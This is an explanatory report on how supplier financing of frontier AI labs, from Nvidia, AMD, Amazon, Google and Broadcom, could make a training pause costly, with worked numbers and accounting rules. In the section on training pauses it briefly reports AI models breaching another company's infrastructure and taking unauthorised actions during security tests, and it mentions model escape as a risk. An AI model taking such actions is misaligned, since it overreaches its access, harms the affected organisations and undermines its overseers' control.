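# How circular vendor financing could lock frontier AI labs into continued scaling

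## What circular vendor financing and a pause mean

Circular vendor financing means that a supplier funds a customer, or guarantees the customer's debts, and the customer commits to buy from that supplier. It became a common way to pay for AI in 2025 and 2026. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and cloud companies such as Microsoft invested in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the labs agreed to buy chips or computing power for years ahead. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have such deals.

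Most of the debate about these deals concerns investors. In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, the economist Smith (2025) describes two fears. The deals may inflate companies' revenue, leading investors to overvalue them, and they may tie the fortunes of all the AI companies together. According to Capacity's *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, named circular financing one of the three biggest risks to global financial stability. But Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, told the German broadcaster DW that the big technology companies are rich enough to absorb the risk.

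A third worry concerns safety, since a lab may need to stop or slow the training of new models until it knows how to control them. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The lock-in claim is that a lab may be unable to afford that option if it owes its suppliers billions of dollars a year and can pay only by selling ever better models.

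### Why labs need so much compute, and who sells it

In the AI industry, "compute" means chips, the data centres that house them, and rented processing time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute among three competing uses. Inference is running finished models for customers, for example to answer questions or write code. Capability research is the training runs and experiments that lead to stronger models. Safety research looks for ways to keep those models from doing harm.

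Scaling, or training successive models with ever more compute, has driven much of the recent progress in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute at fivefold a year. It estimates that the compute for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million and projects a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Beyond the final training run, a lab also pays for experiments and for serving its users. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), reports from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending, so most of that spending went on work that had yet to earn anything. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told R&D World that companies at the frontier "are just going to need access to capital".

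Chipmakers sell chips to cloud providers, which run the data centres and rent computing capacity to the labs. The largest cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Smaller ones that specialise in renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds, and they often borrow against their chips to buy more.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that one gigawatt of capacity (the industry measures large sites by the power they draw) can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Building a site that size takes 24 to 36 months, according to Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule*, so a lab must order capacity long before it knows how much it will need. Builders and their lenders want some assurance in return, usually a take-or-pay commitment, under which the lab owes the money whether or not it uses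 the capacity. Payments generally start on delivery, so a lab that signs today may pay nothing for two or three years.

### Vendor financing in ordinary trade

In vendor financing, a supplier lends a customer money to buy the supplier's goods, lets the customer pay later, or takes shares in the customer's business. The practice is old and mostly unremarkable. Smith, on the blog Noahpinion, gives the example of General Motors, whose lending arm lets people borrow to buy GM cars. Hardly anyone objects, because people really want the cars. Suppliers tend to offer vendor financing when they are more optimistic about a customer's prospects than the customer's bank is.

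If a supplier funds a customer to secure a sale and the customer fails, the supplier loses both a buyer and the money it put in, as the Financial Times observed in *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't* (2026).

Some circular deals are deceptive. Smith imagines two start-ups that secretly agree to buy advertising space from each other, so that both can show investors higher revenue although neither has earned anything. This is round-trip revenue, meaning sales with little or no economic substance that the buyer pays for with the seller's own money. Smith thinks the AI deals are more like GM's car loans, since OpenAI needs chips to do its business. A deal can therefore be circular and still deliver something the buyer wants, although accounting rules make finer distinctions.

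### The circle in round numbers

Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a lab in exchange for shares. On the same day, the lab signs a contract to buy $10 billion of the supplier's capacity over five years, and it pays each year's $2 billion bill from the investment. After five years, the supplier has its $10 billion back, has recorded $10 billion of sales, and still owns the shares. Its only net expense is the cost of building and running the capacity. The lab has paid for five years of compute with shares in the company.

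For five years, the lab can pay the vendor without revenue from its own customers. If it stopped training for a year, it would still have the money for that year's bill. Circular financing that matches the lab's bills dollar for dollar therefore does little by itself to prevent a pause.

The lab's position changes when it commits to spend more than the supplier invests. Suppose the supplier's backing impresses other investors and lenders, and the lab commits to spend $30 billion over the same five years. It now owes $6 billion a year, and the supplier's $10 billion runs out after twenty months. The lab still owes the other $20 billion, which must come from its customers or new investors.

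A supplier can get a similar result without providing cash by promising a data centre's owner that it will pay the rent if the lab cannot. The owner then borrows to build the data centre, and the lab takes on a lease that it could not have signed on its own credit. The best-known real deal began as a cash investment. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to fill its data centres with Nvidia chips.

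### Three ways of slowing down

People use "pause" and "slowdown" loosely, but the things they mean by these words cost a lab different amounts. To compare those costs, we assume that each year the invented lab pays $6 billion for capacity and $2 billion for everything else, and earns $5 billion from customers. It has $10 billion in the bank. Half of its capacity goes to training and research, and it expects its next model to add $3 billion a year in revenue.

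A training pause is a halt to training more capable models while existing ones stay on sale. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that two leading labs tried short, partial pauses in the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models breached the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. A two-week pause would delay roughly $115 million of revenue for the invented lab, an amount it would barely notice. A six-month pause would delay $1.5 billion, though the effect on revenue would start only on the date when the next model would have gone on sale.

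The lab can offset that loss with whatever it earns from the idle training chips. The simplest proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a temporary pause during which a lab spends all its compute on serving customers. Half of the invented lab's capacity costs $1.5 billion for six months. If customers bought all of it at that price, the pause would pay for itself, and if they bought none of it, the lab would bear the whole loss. The evidence on likely demand is mixed. Gan quotes an Anthropic filing in which the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it may hold infrastructure that suits them poorly.

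A release delay means holding back a finished model from customers. The lab has already paid for the training and goes without the income. A six-month delay costs the invented lab the same $1.5 billion as a six-month pause, but the loss starts immediately, and the delay frees no training chips to offset it. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten, separated the risks of people using a powerful model from the risks of merely possessing one, such as theft or the model's escape during internal use. A release delay addresses the risks from outside users, but only stopping the training keeps the lab from possessing the model. Anthropic promised at the time to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support either measure, which shows that it already saw slowing down as partly a financial matter.

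In a general slowdown, training continues at a lower speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory paper about two rival firms, represents speed as a number from zero (a pause) to one (a race at full speed), and a slowdown is any value in between. In practice, a lab would slow down by moving compute to other uses. The think tank IFP defines "pacing" as shifting resources out of risky automated research and into serving customers or making that research safer. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a rule requiring at least 70 percent of compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent to go to published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for everything else.

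Cutting the compute used for capability research slows that research less than proportionally. In Gan's model, halving capability research's share of compute cuts the pace to about 71 percent of its previous rate, so an AI model that would have taken twelve months takes about seventeen. The hypothetical lab would lose five months of the new revenue, or $1.25 billion, and could sell the freed quarter of its capacity in the meantime. It would earn nothing from that capacity if it used it for safety research.

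A lab's pause runway is how long its cash would last after a pause. It equals the lab's cash divided by the yearly gap between its bills and its revenue. The invented lab has $10 billion in cash and a yearly gap of $3 billion, so its runway is forty months. If customers drift to a rival's newer model and yearly revenue falls by $1 billion, the runway falls to thirty months. If the lab instead adds $2 billion a year by selling its idle capacity, the runway grows to ten years.

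Those calculations assume a flat bill, but a real lab's bill climbs as the capacity it ordered years earlier arrives. Growing compute does help a lab that waits. Gan assumes that a lab's compute quadruples in a year, which would let a lab that starts a year late follow its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. But somebody has to pay for the compute as it arrives, and if prices hold, the bill quadruples too.

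### The lock-in claim as a chain

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make the claim directly in *Who Can Say No?*. They cite an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that capital on this scale "bets on speed" and conclude that such capital "will not let the companies slow down either." They do not spell out the steps in between, and they are writing about capital in general, not supplier financing specifically. Applied to supplier financing, the argument needs something like the following steps, each of which can fail.

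1. Supplier money lets a lab sign larger commitments than it otherwise could. This fails if banks or ordinary shareholders would have put up the same sums.
2. The commitments are fixed. This fails if the lab can cancel, postpone or resell the capacity. Hyperscalers' own leases on data centres often contain exit clauses, according to Capacity, and a lab's contracts might too.
3. Fixed bills, which rise as the capacity arrives, need growing revenue. This fails if the lab already earns enough, or if it has the reserves or the patient investors to carry a shortfall.
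4. Growing revenue needs better models. This fails if the lab can find new customers, or charge more, for the models it already has.
5. Better models need scaling. This fails if better methods can do the work of more compute.
6. So a pause threatens the lab's solvency, meaning its ability to pay what it owes, and a lab in that position will be reluctant to pause. This fails if the pause is shorter than the runway, or if the creditors would sooner renegotiate than bankrupt their customer.

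A step may hold for one lab but not another, or hold only partly. For example, a pause that only halved a lab's profits could still influence the people who decide whether to pause.

Even if every step held, a lab's reluctance to pause could also be explained by debt of any kind or by competition. A lab that had borrowed the same billions from a bank would face the same bills, so the circular deals matter only to the extent that they make the commitments larger, or the terms harder or softer than a bank's. Competition could lead even a lab that owed nothing to refuse to pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm may be unwilling to hold back because it expects its competitor to keep going. Anthropic now gives a version of this argument in its own safety policy, which says that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would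 set the pace.

The supplier's incentives also differ from a bank's. If it owns shares in the lab, it has a reason to be lenient about the bills, because it would lose its investment if the lab went bankrupt. But it also sells the lab compute, so it could be less lenient if the lab scales more slowly and buys less.

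## How supplier money reaches the labs

Suppliers back frontier labs with cash, rights to shares, loans, and promises to cover other people's losses. The conditions for payment matter for a pause. If a lab slows down, a supplier can stop payments that fall due as each data centre opens, but it cannot take back money it has already paid for shares.

The published figures also vary in how firm they are. A letter of intent records a plan that either side can drop, while a signed contract binds both sides, though often only under certain conditions. Companies sometimes announce an amount without publishing the contract, and newspapers report amounts that are still under negotiation. Some of the biggest figures in the debate about circular financing come from letters of intent or newspaper reports and never became signed contracts.

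### Shares paid for at once or in stages

In the simplest deal, the supplier buys new shares in the lab. The lab receives the cash at once, and the supplier loses its stake if the lab fails.

In a staged deal, the supplier promises a sum and pays it in instalments as one of the parties reaches agreed milestones. Suppose a supplier promises a lab $10 billion, at $1 billion for each of ten data centres. If the lab stops building after three, it keeps $3 billion and gives up the other $7 billion. It doesn't need that money if it ordered only three data centres. But labs order capacity two or three years ahead, so it may already owe rent on all ten. It would then lose the supplier's contribution at the same time as it gave up the revenue from its next model.

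An instalment may depend on how much capacity the lab installs, how much revenue it earns, or how much compute the supplier delivers. Real deals contain all three conditions, and a pause in training would affect each one differently.

### Warrants for a large customer

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, used one to win OpenAI as a customer in October 2025. OpenAI plans to install six gigawatts of AMD chips under the signed agreement, and AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million of its shares at one cent each. Those shares were about a tenth of the company, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for all of them.

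OpenAI earns the AMD shares in portions. According to AMD's filing with US regulators, the first portion becomes available when OpenAI deploys its first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026. The rest follows as purchases rise to six gigawatts. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial milestones, and AMD's share price must reach a series of targets ending at $600. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion.

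AMD gives OpenAI a warrant for AMD shares instead of cash. OpenAI pays for the chips itself and recovers part of the cost only if AMD's shares do well. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost of the warrant, because their stakes shrink when OpenAI takes its shares. AMD must account for the warrant as a discount to the customer.

The warrant discourages OpenAI from slowing down because the potential reward is very large, and OpenAI loses some of the shares for every gigawatt of chips it does not buy. The shares also depend on AMD's share price reaching set targets. A pause across the whole industry would probably lower that price, so OpenAI might not receive shares for which it had already bought enough chips.

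### Nvidia and OpenAI, from $100 billion to $30 billion

Under the letter of intent that Nvidia and OpenAI signed in September 2025, OpenAI would deploy at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as each gigawatt came into service, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. At Huang's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's money would have covered a fifth of the cost, and OpenAI would have had to find the other $40 billion.

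Nvidia's $100 billion plan with OpenAI was the most direct link between supplier money and construction in any of the large deals. If it had become a contract, OpenAI would have lost roughly $10 billion for each gigawatt it left unbuilt. But it was only a letter of intent. In November 2025 Nvidia listed the ten-gigawatt partnership among the highlights of its quarter, but warned investors that there might be no final agreement. At the end of January 2026, after reports that the plan had stalled, Huang told reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment".

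The following month, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round. Nvidia was now buying shares alongside other investors, and the payment no longer rose with each gigawatt.

Nvidia's smaller investment did not lead OpenAI to plan smaller orders. In August 2026, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's commitments at about twelve gigawatts of Nvidia compute, two more than in the letter of intent. That total includes planned commitments, so OpenAI may not have signed for all of it. Even so, either OpenAI's plans never depended on the $100 billion, or other support replaced it, as happened in Ohio.

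### The Ohio guarantee

In July 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia was in talks to support a ten-gigawatt campus that OpenAI planned to rent in southern Ohio. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the talks covered a $250 billion guarantee and $350 billion of financing for chips. The guarantee would have backed OpenAI's lease and the construction debt, according to BTW Media, which noted that Reuters could not verify the report. The talks produced no contract for either sum. Investors worried about how much risk Nvidia was taking on, and the talks narrowed to the first phase of the project (State of AI, *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent*, 2026).

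Nvidia signed a smaller guarantee in August. Nvidia (2026) announced that SB Energy, a developer that belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the campus and rent it to OpenAI for 20 years. In its accounts for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) reports that its guarantees are capped at $105 billion, for buildings that can power about 4.25 gigawatts of computers. It also has the option to support a further 3.8 gigawatts. Before this deal, Nvidia's guarantees for data-centre leases totalled at most $3.5 billion.

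The new guarantee is a residual-value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum. *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* (Dina, 2026) compares it to a car lease, in which someone promises that the car will still be worth a set amount when the driver returns it. OpenAI pays the rent, and Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or fails to pay. SB Energy must then look for a new tenant at the same price and, failing that, try to sell. Nvidia pays only the shortfall that remains.

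Suppose the guaranteed value of one building's lease is $12 billion, and OpenAI defaults. If SB Energy finds a tenant whose lease is worth $9 billion, Nvidia pays $3 billion. If it finds a tenant on the original terms, Nvidia pays nothing. Nvidia can also take over the lease itself, or put off the decision for up to a year while it covers some of the project's costs.

The distinction between the buildings and the rent is slightly less clear than Dina's title suggests, since Nvidia describes its support as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a residual value. But OpenAI cannot shift the cost to Nvidia when money is short, because it has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays out. State of AI points out that this promise is circular too, because it falls due only when OpenAI has already failed to pay its landlord. That is a fair criticism if OpenAI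 is bankrupt. If OpenAI is solvent and simply stops paying, the promise still matters, because it prevents OpenAI from using the guarantee to get out of the lease cheaply during a pause.

In return for its guarantee, Nvidia gets a site that will use only its chips, with limited exceptions, and it expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of chips installed there. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Asked whether this is circular financing, Nvidia answers, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is accurate about the rent but omits the reason for the guarantee. OpenAI's credit rating is too weak to secure such a site alone, a problem Nvidia says frontier labs have in general. Lenders will therefore rely on Nvidia's credit, and OpenAI will fill the site with Nvidia's products. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

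When Nvidia signed, the money to build the campus had not yet been raised. Citing people familiar with the plans, Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) reports that the project would raise both equity and debt but that its owners had not settled the amounts. According to Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), Nvidia now bears much of the risk that lenders would otherwise face over what the site is worth without OpenAI.

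Nvidia thinks the worry is small, because other AI companies could use the same chips and buildings. State of AI counters that Nvidia would need a new tenant just after OpenAI, the best-known AI lab, had failed, which would be a bad time to look for one. Either could be right, depending on why OpenAI failed. If it lost its customers to a rival, the rival might want the site, but if demand for AI collapsed, nobody would.

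Nvidia's guarantee takes effect in stages, as each of nine phases opens. The first is due to open in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins early in 2028. OpenAI has said that it will pay only as completed capacity becomes available, according to Arkolith's *Nvidia Backs OpenAI Ohio Campus With SB Energy Deal*. If construction stopped after three phases, Nvidia would guarantee only those three and OpenAI would owe rent only on them. Unlike the letter of intent, this arrangement gives OpenAI no bonus for finishing the other six.

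### Chips that a neocloud buys and rents out

Suppliers also support the neoclouds that rent chips to labs. Nvidia's accounts list $36 billion of signed "AI cloud agreements" with such companies. The neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting the resulting capacity. If the neocloud finds a customer willing to pay more, it can sell that customer the capacity instead, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks accordingly. Under some conditions, Nvidia also receives a share of the neocloud's revenue.

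Nvidia therefore bears the risk that nobody else wants the chips. It separately guarantees up to $3.5 billion of neoclouds' data-centre leases, against which the neoclouds have set aside $712 million. It has also signed about $20 billion of data-centre leases that begin in its 2028 and 2029 financial years, and it expects to pass them on to other companies before then.

The lab at the end of this chain is party only to a rental contract with the neocloud. Anthropic, for example, has a multi-year deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Nvidia's support makes more chips available to rent, perhaps at lower prices, but gives the lab no money that it could lose by pausing. It also doesn't obviously help a lab that wants to leave its contract, since it protects the neocloud mainly while the neocloud is still looking for customers. Once the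 lab has signed, the cost of a pause depends on its contract with the neocloud.

### Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers

Anthropic buys compute from four companies that have also invested in it. Some of their money comes with no published conditions, but Amazon and Google hold back large sums until milestones are met.

| Investor | Money for Anthropic | Condition on later instalments | What Anthropic buys |
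|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion paid by June 2026; $15 billion still available (signed) | Amazon delivers agreed amounts of compute | At least $110 billion of cloud services from May 2026 to April 2036 (signed) |
| Google | $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion later, agreed in spring 2026 (signed) | Google can require Anthropic to reach revenue targets | Several gigawatts of capacity on Google's chips from 2027 (signed) |
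| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion (announced November 2025) | None announced | $30 billion of cloud services (announced) |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion (announced November 2025) | None announced | Initially up to one gigawatt of Nvidia systems (announced) |

Amazon had lent Anthropic $8 billion in convertible notes by the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on Amazon's accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon bought another $10 billion of shares, half of it through a new $20 billion facility.

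The rest of that facility opens as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute, according to capefearadvisors, which worked from Amazon's quarterly report. When the deal was announced in April, CNBC reported that the money depended on "commercial milestones", according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That could mean Anthropic's sales, in which case Anthropic would lose the money if its growth slowed, but Amazon's report is the better evidence. A training pause would therefore not itself hold up the money, though asking Amazon to deliver later probably would. The facility also expires thirty months after Anthropic lists its shares, so postponing deliveries beyond that date could forfeit whatever remained.

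Google's condition could affect a pause more directly, because a pause that held back Anthropic's revenue could also hold back Google's investment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that contracts Anthropic published when it applied to list its shares let Google make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had already passed $30 billion when it announced its April deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). With revenue growing that fast, a target that looked ambitious in early spring might have been easy to meet by summer.

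Under another agreement, Google may buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the public offering price. Any purchase would reduce what Google still had to provide under its other financing, so the $10 billion is not in addition to the $40 billion.

Amazon's investment is also small next to Anthropic's purchases. In the April deal, Amazon offered to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. The full $25 billion would cover less than a quarter of that spending. Microsoft's $5 billion investment would cover a sixth of Anthropic's planned spending with Microsoft. Anthropic must earn the rest from customers or raise it from other investors.

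None of this gives the suppliers much formal control. Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic in June 2026 and cannot go above 15 percent, according to Fortune (2026), while Rijo reports a 12 percent limit for Amazon. The shares that Anthropic created mainly for "strategic business partners" carry no votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). A supplier that disliked a pause would have to rely on its contracts rather than its votes, withholding money that depended on a milestone or declining to relax a payment schedule.

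### Borrowing the rent from Broadcom

Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, lends Anthropic the money to rent chips from Broadcom. Under a signed agreement that took effect in March 2026, Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion. The loans replace the quarterly payments that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom on its lease, and Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash.

According to Rijo, the interest rate is 9 percent a year, rising to 13 percent during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it. If Anthropic borrowed $1 billion for rent and let the interest build up for three years, it would owe about $1.3 billion.

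While Anthropic can draw on this loan, the chips cost it no cash, so an unexpected loss of revenue does less immediate harm and Anthropic could sustain a pause for longer. But the debt grows at 9 percent whether or not the chips earn anything. A lab that used the loan to get through a short pause would owe more afterward, and would need more revenue later than if it had paid the rent on time. If Anthropic never repays, Broadcom bears the loss, because it supplied the chips without collecting the rent.

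### How Anthropic financed its first large buildout

The most detailed public account of supplier support is a case study by the research group Epoch AI, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). It examines Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue at the time. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for data centres. Investors committed much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

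The chips are more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI processors, which Anthropic agreed to rent for five years. AI XPV Platform, a company created solely for this deal, borrows money to buy the equipment, leases it to Anthropic, and repays the lenders from the rent. The lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, committed $34.5 billion. They release it in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives, so the amount they have lent stays roughly in line with the value of the equipment they could seize.

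Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of that debt but lends none of it. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers most of what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last.

If Anthropic defaulted with the whole debt outstanding and a sale of the equipment raised $20 billion, the protected lenders would receive that $20 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion they were owed, and the unprotected lenders would lose all $4.5 billion. The guarantee moves most of the risk of Anthropic's failure to Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more chips.

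The interest rates give some idea of what the guarantee is worth. Most of the protected debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent, while the unprotected debt pays 8.5 percent. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the protected lenders are also repaid before the others.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The lock-in claim depends on whether Anthropic could have made the same commitment without its suppliers. Some investors were willing to lend the unprotected $4.5 billion against Anthropic's own promises. If they had been willing to lend the whole amount at 8.5 percent, Broadcom's guarantee only saved Anthropic some interest, and circular financing added little to the size of its commitments. But nobody tested whether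 they would. Suppliers backed around nine-tenths of the debt that Epoch AI identified, and investors who lend $4.5 billion without that backing may not be willing to lend $50 billion.

The data centres are financed in a similar way, with one more company in the chain. Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents the buildings from their owners, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying its rent.

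At the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf must complete the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent on each one when it opens, under a ten-year lease. Google can cover missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the project's debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. This is the reverse of the AMD deal, in which the supplier gave share rights to its customer. Even with Google's backing, the project's debt carries 7.75 percent interest, which Epoch AI attributes to risks such as construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

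Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the chip financing as the start of a programme for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, whose intended customers also include OpenAI. In October 2026, several banks and Blackstone announced a further $63 billion transaction with Broadcom to supply Anthropic with compute from 2027, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026).

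### Which money depends on continued building

A lab could slow down by taking less capacity, or by taking all the capacity it ordered but no longer using it to train stronger models. Most conditions in these deals concern capacity, so the two choices would have different effects.

| Support | If the lab delays or cancels capacity | If the lab stops training but takes the capacity |
|---|---|---|
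| Shares already paid for, such as Amazon's first $18 billion in Anthropic | The lab keeps the money | The lab keeps the money |
| Payment per gigawatt, as in Nvidia's 2025 letter of intent | Payments stop | Payments continue |
| AMD's warrant for OpenAI | OpenAI earns fewer shares | OpenAI can still earn the shares, if AMD's share price is high enough |
| Amazon's remaining $15 billion for Anthropic | Payments probably slow or stop | Payments continue |
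| Google's later $30 billion for Anthropic | Depends on the effect on revenue | Depends on the effect on revenue |
| Nvidia's Ohio guarantee | Covers only the buildings that open | Remains in force |
| Broadcom's loans for Anthropic's rent | Covers only the chips that Anthropic leases | Remains available |

A lab could stop training, sell the spare capacity to customers, and still meet the capacity conditions set by AMD and Amazon. The exception is Google's revenue targets, which would penalise a pause if Anthropic needed a better model to keep its sales growing. The conditions therefore discourage cutting orders much more than they discourage pausing training.

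Guarantees and loans also put pressure on a lab, by leaving it with long-term rent. They persuade others to build and lend, and once the capacity opens, the lab owes years of rent on it. This support doesn't reward growth directly. Nobody pays OpenAI to open the next building in Ohio, and Broadcom's promise to the lenders doesn't reward Anthropic for growing. In mid-2026, Anthropic stood to lose at most $45 billion from Amazon and Google by missing milestones, but it had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon alone.

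## How the deals are booked as revenue

When a supplier has funded its customer, accounting rules determine how much of the customer's spending the supplier may report as revenue. These rules matter to the lock-in claim because investors judge suppliers and labs largely by how fast their sales grow, and a lab whose sales don't cover its bills depends on those investors.

### What a supplier may count

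US companies report their sales under the ASC 606 accounting standard. According to *Revenue Recognition Standards*, a brief from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, a company should report revenue as it delivers goods or services, not when it signs the contract, and in the amount it expects to receive for them. A supplier that sells $10 billion of computing capacity evenly over five years therefore reports $2 billion a year, provided it delivers.

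A contract also counts only if the seller will probably collect substantially all of the money, according to Deloitte's *Step 3*, part of its guide to the standard. A lab with little cash and no backers might fail that test. A supplier that invests in the lab gives it cash, which makes it easier for the supplier's sales to the lab to pass the test.

The main safeguard against circular sales is a rule on "consideration payable to a customer", meaning anything of value that a seller gives a buyer. If a shop sells a coat for $100 and gives the buyer $20, it must report $80 in revenue. The rule covers cash, credits and shares, according to Deloitte's *Consideration Payable to a Customer*. The shop need not deduct the $20 if it spends it on something separate, such as flowers from the customer's garden. But if the flowers are worth only $5, it must deduct the other $15, and if it cannot estimate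 their value, it must deduct the whole $20.

The rule also covers payments that a seller makes to someone else on the customer's behalf. Deloitte gives the example of a gas supplier that pays a leasing company so that the supplier's customers can lease gas-powered vehicles for the price of diesel ones. The supplier must deduct those payments from its gas revenue, even though the leasing company buys no gas. A chipmaker that paid part of a lab's data-centre rent to win an order would be in much the same position.

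### Shares, warrants and guarantees

When a supplier buys shares in a lab, the accounting depends on whether the shares are worth what the supplier paid. If $10 billion buys shares worth $10 billion, the supplier has exchanged one asset for another and reports its sales to the lab in full. If the shares are worth only $8 billion, the other $2 billion is a discount on the compute, and the supplier should report $8 billion of sales instead of $10 billion.

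A private company's shares can be hard to value, and the best evidence is usually what other investors paid. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI alongside other investors, so its auditors can compare the price it paid with the price the others paid. When a supplier invests alone, it negotiates the price with its own customer, and its auditors don't have that comparison.

Revenue would change little if the two contracts were treated as one, with the lab paying for its compute in shares. Crowe's *Accounting for Share-Based Payment From Customers* advises companies to consider a version of this question, whether shares from a customer are payment for goods or part of a separate investment. Under a single contract, the supplier would value the shares and report that value as revenue, which would again be $10 billion if the shares were worth that much. Overpriced shares inflate revenue under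 either treatment, so their valuation matters more than the circularity of the deal.

Warrants that a supplier gives a customer reduce the supplier's revenue, because it gets nothing for them except the sale. AMD (2025), for example, gave OpenAI a warrant that rewards purchases of AMD's chips. FASB's *ASU 2025-04* (2025), an update to US accounting rules, addresses awards of this type, which the customer usually earns as it buys.

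Suppose a chipmaker sells $30 billion of chips and gives the customer a warrant worth $3 billion on the day of the deal. The customer pays $30 billion, but the chipmaker reports $27 billion in revenue because the warrant counts as a discount. The chipmaker values the warrant under the rules for paying employees in shares, according to Deloitte's *Scope*, and those rules fix the value on the grant date. If the chipmaker's share price then triples, the warrant is worth about $9 billion, but the deduction stays at $3 billion. The chipmaker must also estimate how likely the customer is to earn the warrant, according to RSM's *FASB issues guidance on share-based consideration issued to a customer*. OpenAI's warrant could be worth $96 billion if AMD's shares reach $600, but AMD's revenue would never show a discount of that size.

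Guarantees affect revenue less than their headline amounts suggest. Under US rules, the guarantor records a liability for what the guarantee is worth at the start and discloses the most it might have to pay in the notes to its accounts. If a supplier guarantees up to $10 billion of a lab's lease, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it will have to pay $4 billion, the guarantee is worth roughly $400 million. If the supplier gave the guarantee to win a sale, it should deduct the $400 million from its revenue, just as it would deduct a fee paid to the customer's lender. The $10 billion appears only in the notes. Nvidia's $105 billion cap in Ohio is also a maximum of this kind.

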